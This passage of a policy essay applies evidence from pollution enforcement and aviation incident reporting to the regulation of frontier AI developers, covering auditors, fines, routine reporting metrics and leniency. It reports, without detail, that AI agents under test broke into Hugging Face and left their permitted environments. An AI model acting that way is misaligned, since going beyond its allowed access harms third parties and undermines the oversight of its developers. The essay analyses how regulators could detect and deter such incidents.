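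An earlier experiment in Gujarat tested a change to the system in which plants chose and paid their own private auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Frontier developers in Illinois will hire their own auditors, as the Gujarat plants did before the experiment.

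American environmental policy has recently moved towards persuasion. In December 2025, the EPA's enforcement office told its staff to put "compliance first" by looking for the quickest way to get a company back within the rules before seeking formal penalties. If Shimshack and Ward's results still hold, violations should rise wherever fines become rarer, but testing this will take years of data.

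### From paper mills to AI developers

A wastewater limit is a number that a mill either exceeds or doesn't. Shimshack and Ward also describe truly accidental violations as unusual, because a mill that maintains its equipment can normally control its average monthly discharge. A fine can therefore change the managers' decision directly. By contrast, the AI agents' break-ins surprised the companies testing the agents. The threat of a fine could have made those companies monitor their tests more closely or isolate them better, but nobody there had decided that the agents should attack Hugging Face.

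Frontier AI also has far too few developers for a similar study. The mills provided 32,953 monthly observations under 23 regulators. Ten developers would provide 840 over the same seven years, and if 2% of those months included a violation, there would be about 17 violations. Researchers could hardly separate the effect of a fine from that of a new model or a change of management, especially as the same few companies answer to every regulator.

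The effect of one mill's fine on the others may carry over better to frontier developers, who watch one another closely and whose lawyers will study the first decision to fine a developer. But the effect on the mills more than halved in the second year, and an authority that supervises a handful of companies may go several years without a suitable case. A large case could even weaken deterrence for a while if it occupies most of a small office's staff and other developers conclude that nobody has time to investigate them.

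An AI authority could ask developers for a routine measurement, as pollution regulators do. For example, developers could report each month how many test runs they had reviewed and in how many an agent had left its permitted environment. Anthropic's search of its own records produced a figure of this kind. Engineers wouldn't have to decide whether an incident was serious enough to report. But unlike a mill testing a sample of its discharge, a developer can always lower its figure by searching less thoroughly. The authority would therefore have to specify the search method and repeat some of the searches itself.

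### Leniency for AI incidents

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) examined nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries for lessons that could apply to AI. They identify seven design choices, including who receives the reports, whether near misses count, how the state enforces reporting and whether reporters stay anonymous. They also discuss how a system run by a regulator differs from one run by an agency without enforcement powers, such as the one NASA runs for the FAA. They don't recommend a single model, because the right choice depends on what the system is for.

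Dixon and Frase argued in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) for combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. A voluntary channel could collect the near misses that California's definition leaves out, and companies would still be liable for failing to report the incidents the law covers. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes legal protection for outside researchers who find and report flaws in AI systems. That protection would help an authority learn about problems that a developer has missed or would rather not report.

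Copying the aviation system exactly would be difficult. Pilots report to NASA to protect their own licences, but an AI engineer has no licence to lose, and a waived fine benefits only the employer. The engineer needs protection from dismissal. Anonymity is also much harder to provide. A report of a misheard instruction could have come from any of thousands of pilots, while a description of agents escaping from a particular kind of test could identify the developer even with its name removed. The body receiving the reports could still keep them from the enforcement authority, but it might be unable to publish much about them.

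The main objection to leniency is that it can excuse serious negligence, as a case involving Southwest Airlines shows. Under a separate FAA program, airlines can avoid civil penalties by disclosing and fixing their own violations. In March 2007, Southwest told the FAA that it had flown 46 aircraft without mandatory inspections for cracks in the fuselage. It then flew them another 1,451 times before completing the inspections, which found cracks in six of the aircraft. An FAA supervisor with close ties to the airline had allowed these flights, and the full story came out because two FAA inspectors complained. Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million, or about $122 for each of the roughly 61,000 flights involved.

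Supporters of leniency can reply that the program's rules didn't excuse Southwest, because an airline had to stop a violation once it had disclosed it. The supervisor failed to enforce that condition. Strict exclusions and short deadlines also limit what a careless company can gain. ASRS excludes deliberate violations and accidents, and the EPA excludes serious harm and repeat violations. Evidence from American states suggests that such limits matter. Legal privilege for companies' environmental audits tended to reduce pollution, but sweeping immunity from penalties tended to increase it.

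Excluding the worst incidents from leniency removes the reason to confess in the cases where an authority most needs to know. Aviation can exclude accidents because a crashed aircraft is almost impossible to hide, but an AI agent's break-in can go unnoticed. If the law offers leniency for near misses but none once somebody has been harmed, a developer that discovers serious harm again has much more to lose by reporting it than by staying silent. A legislature that excludes the worst incidents would therefore also need a heavy separate penalty for concealment, or personal liability for the executives who approve it.
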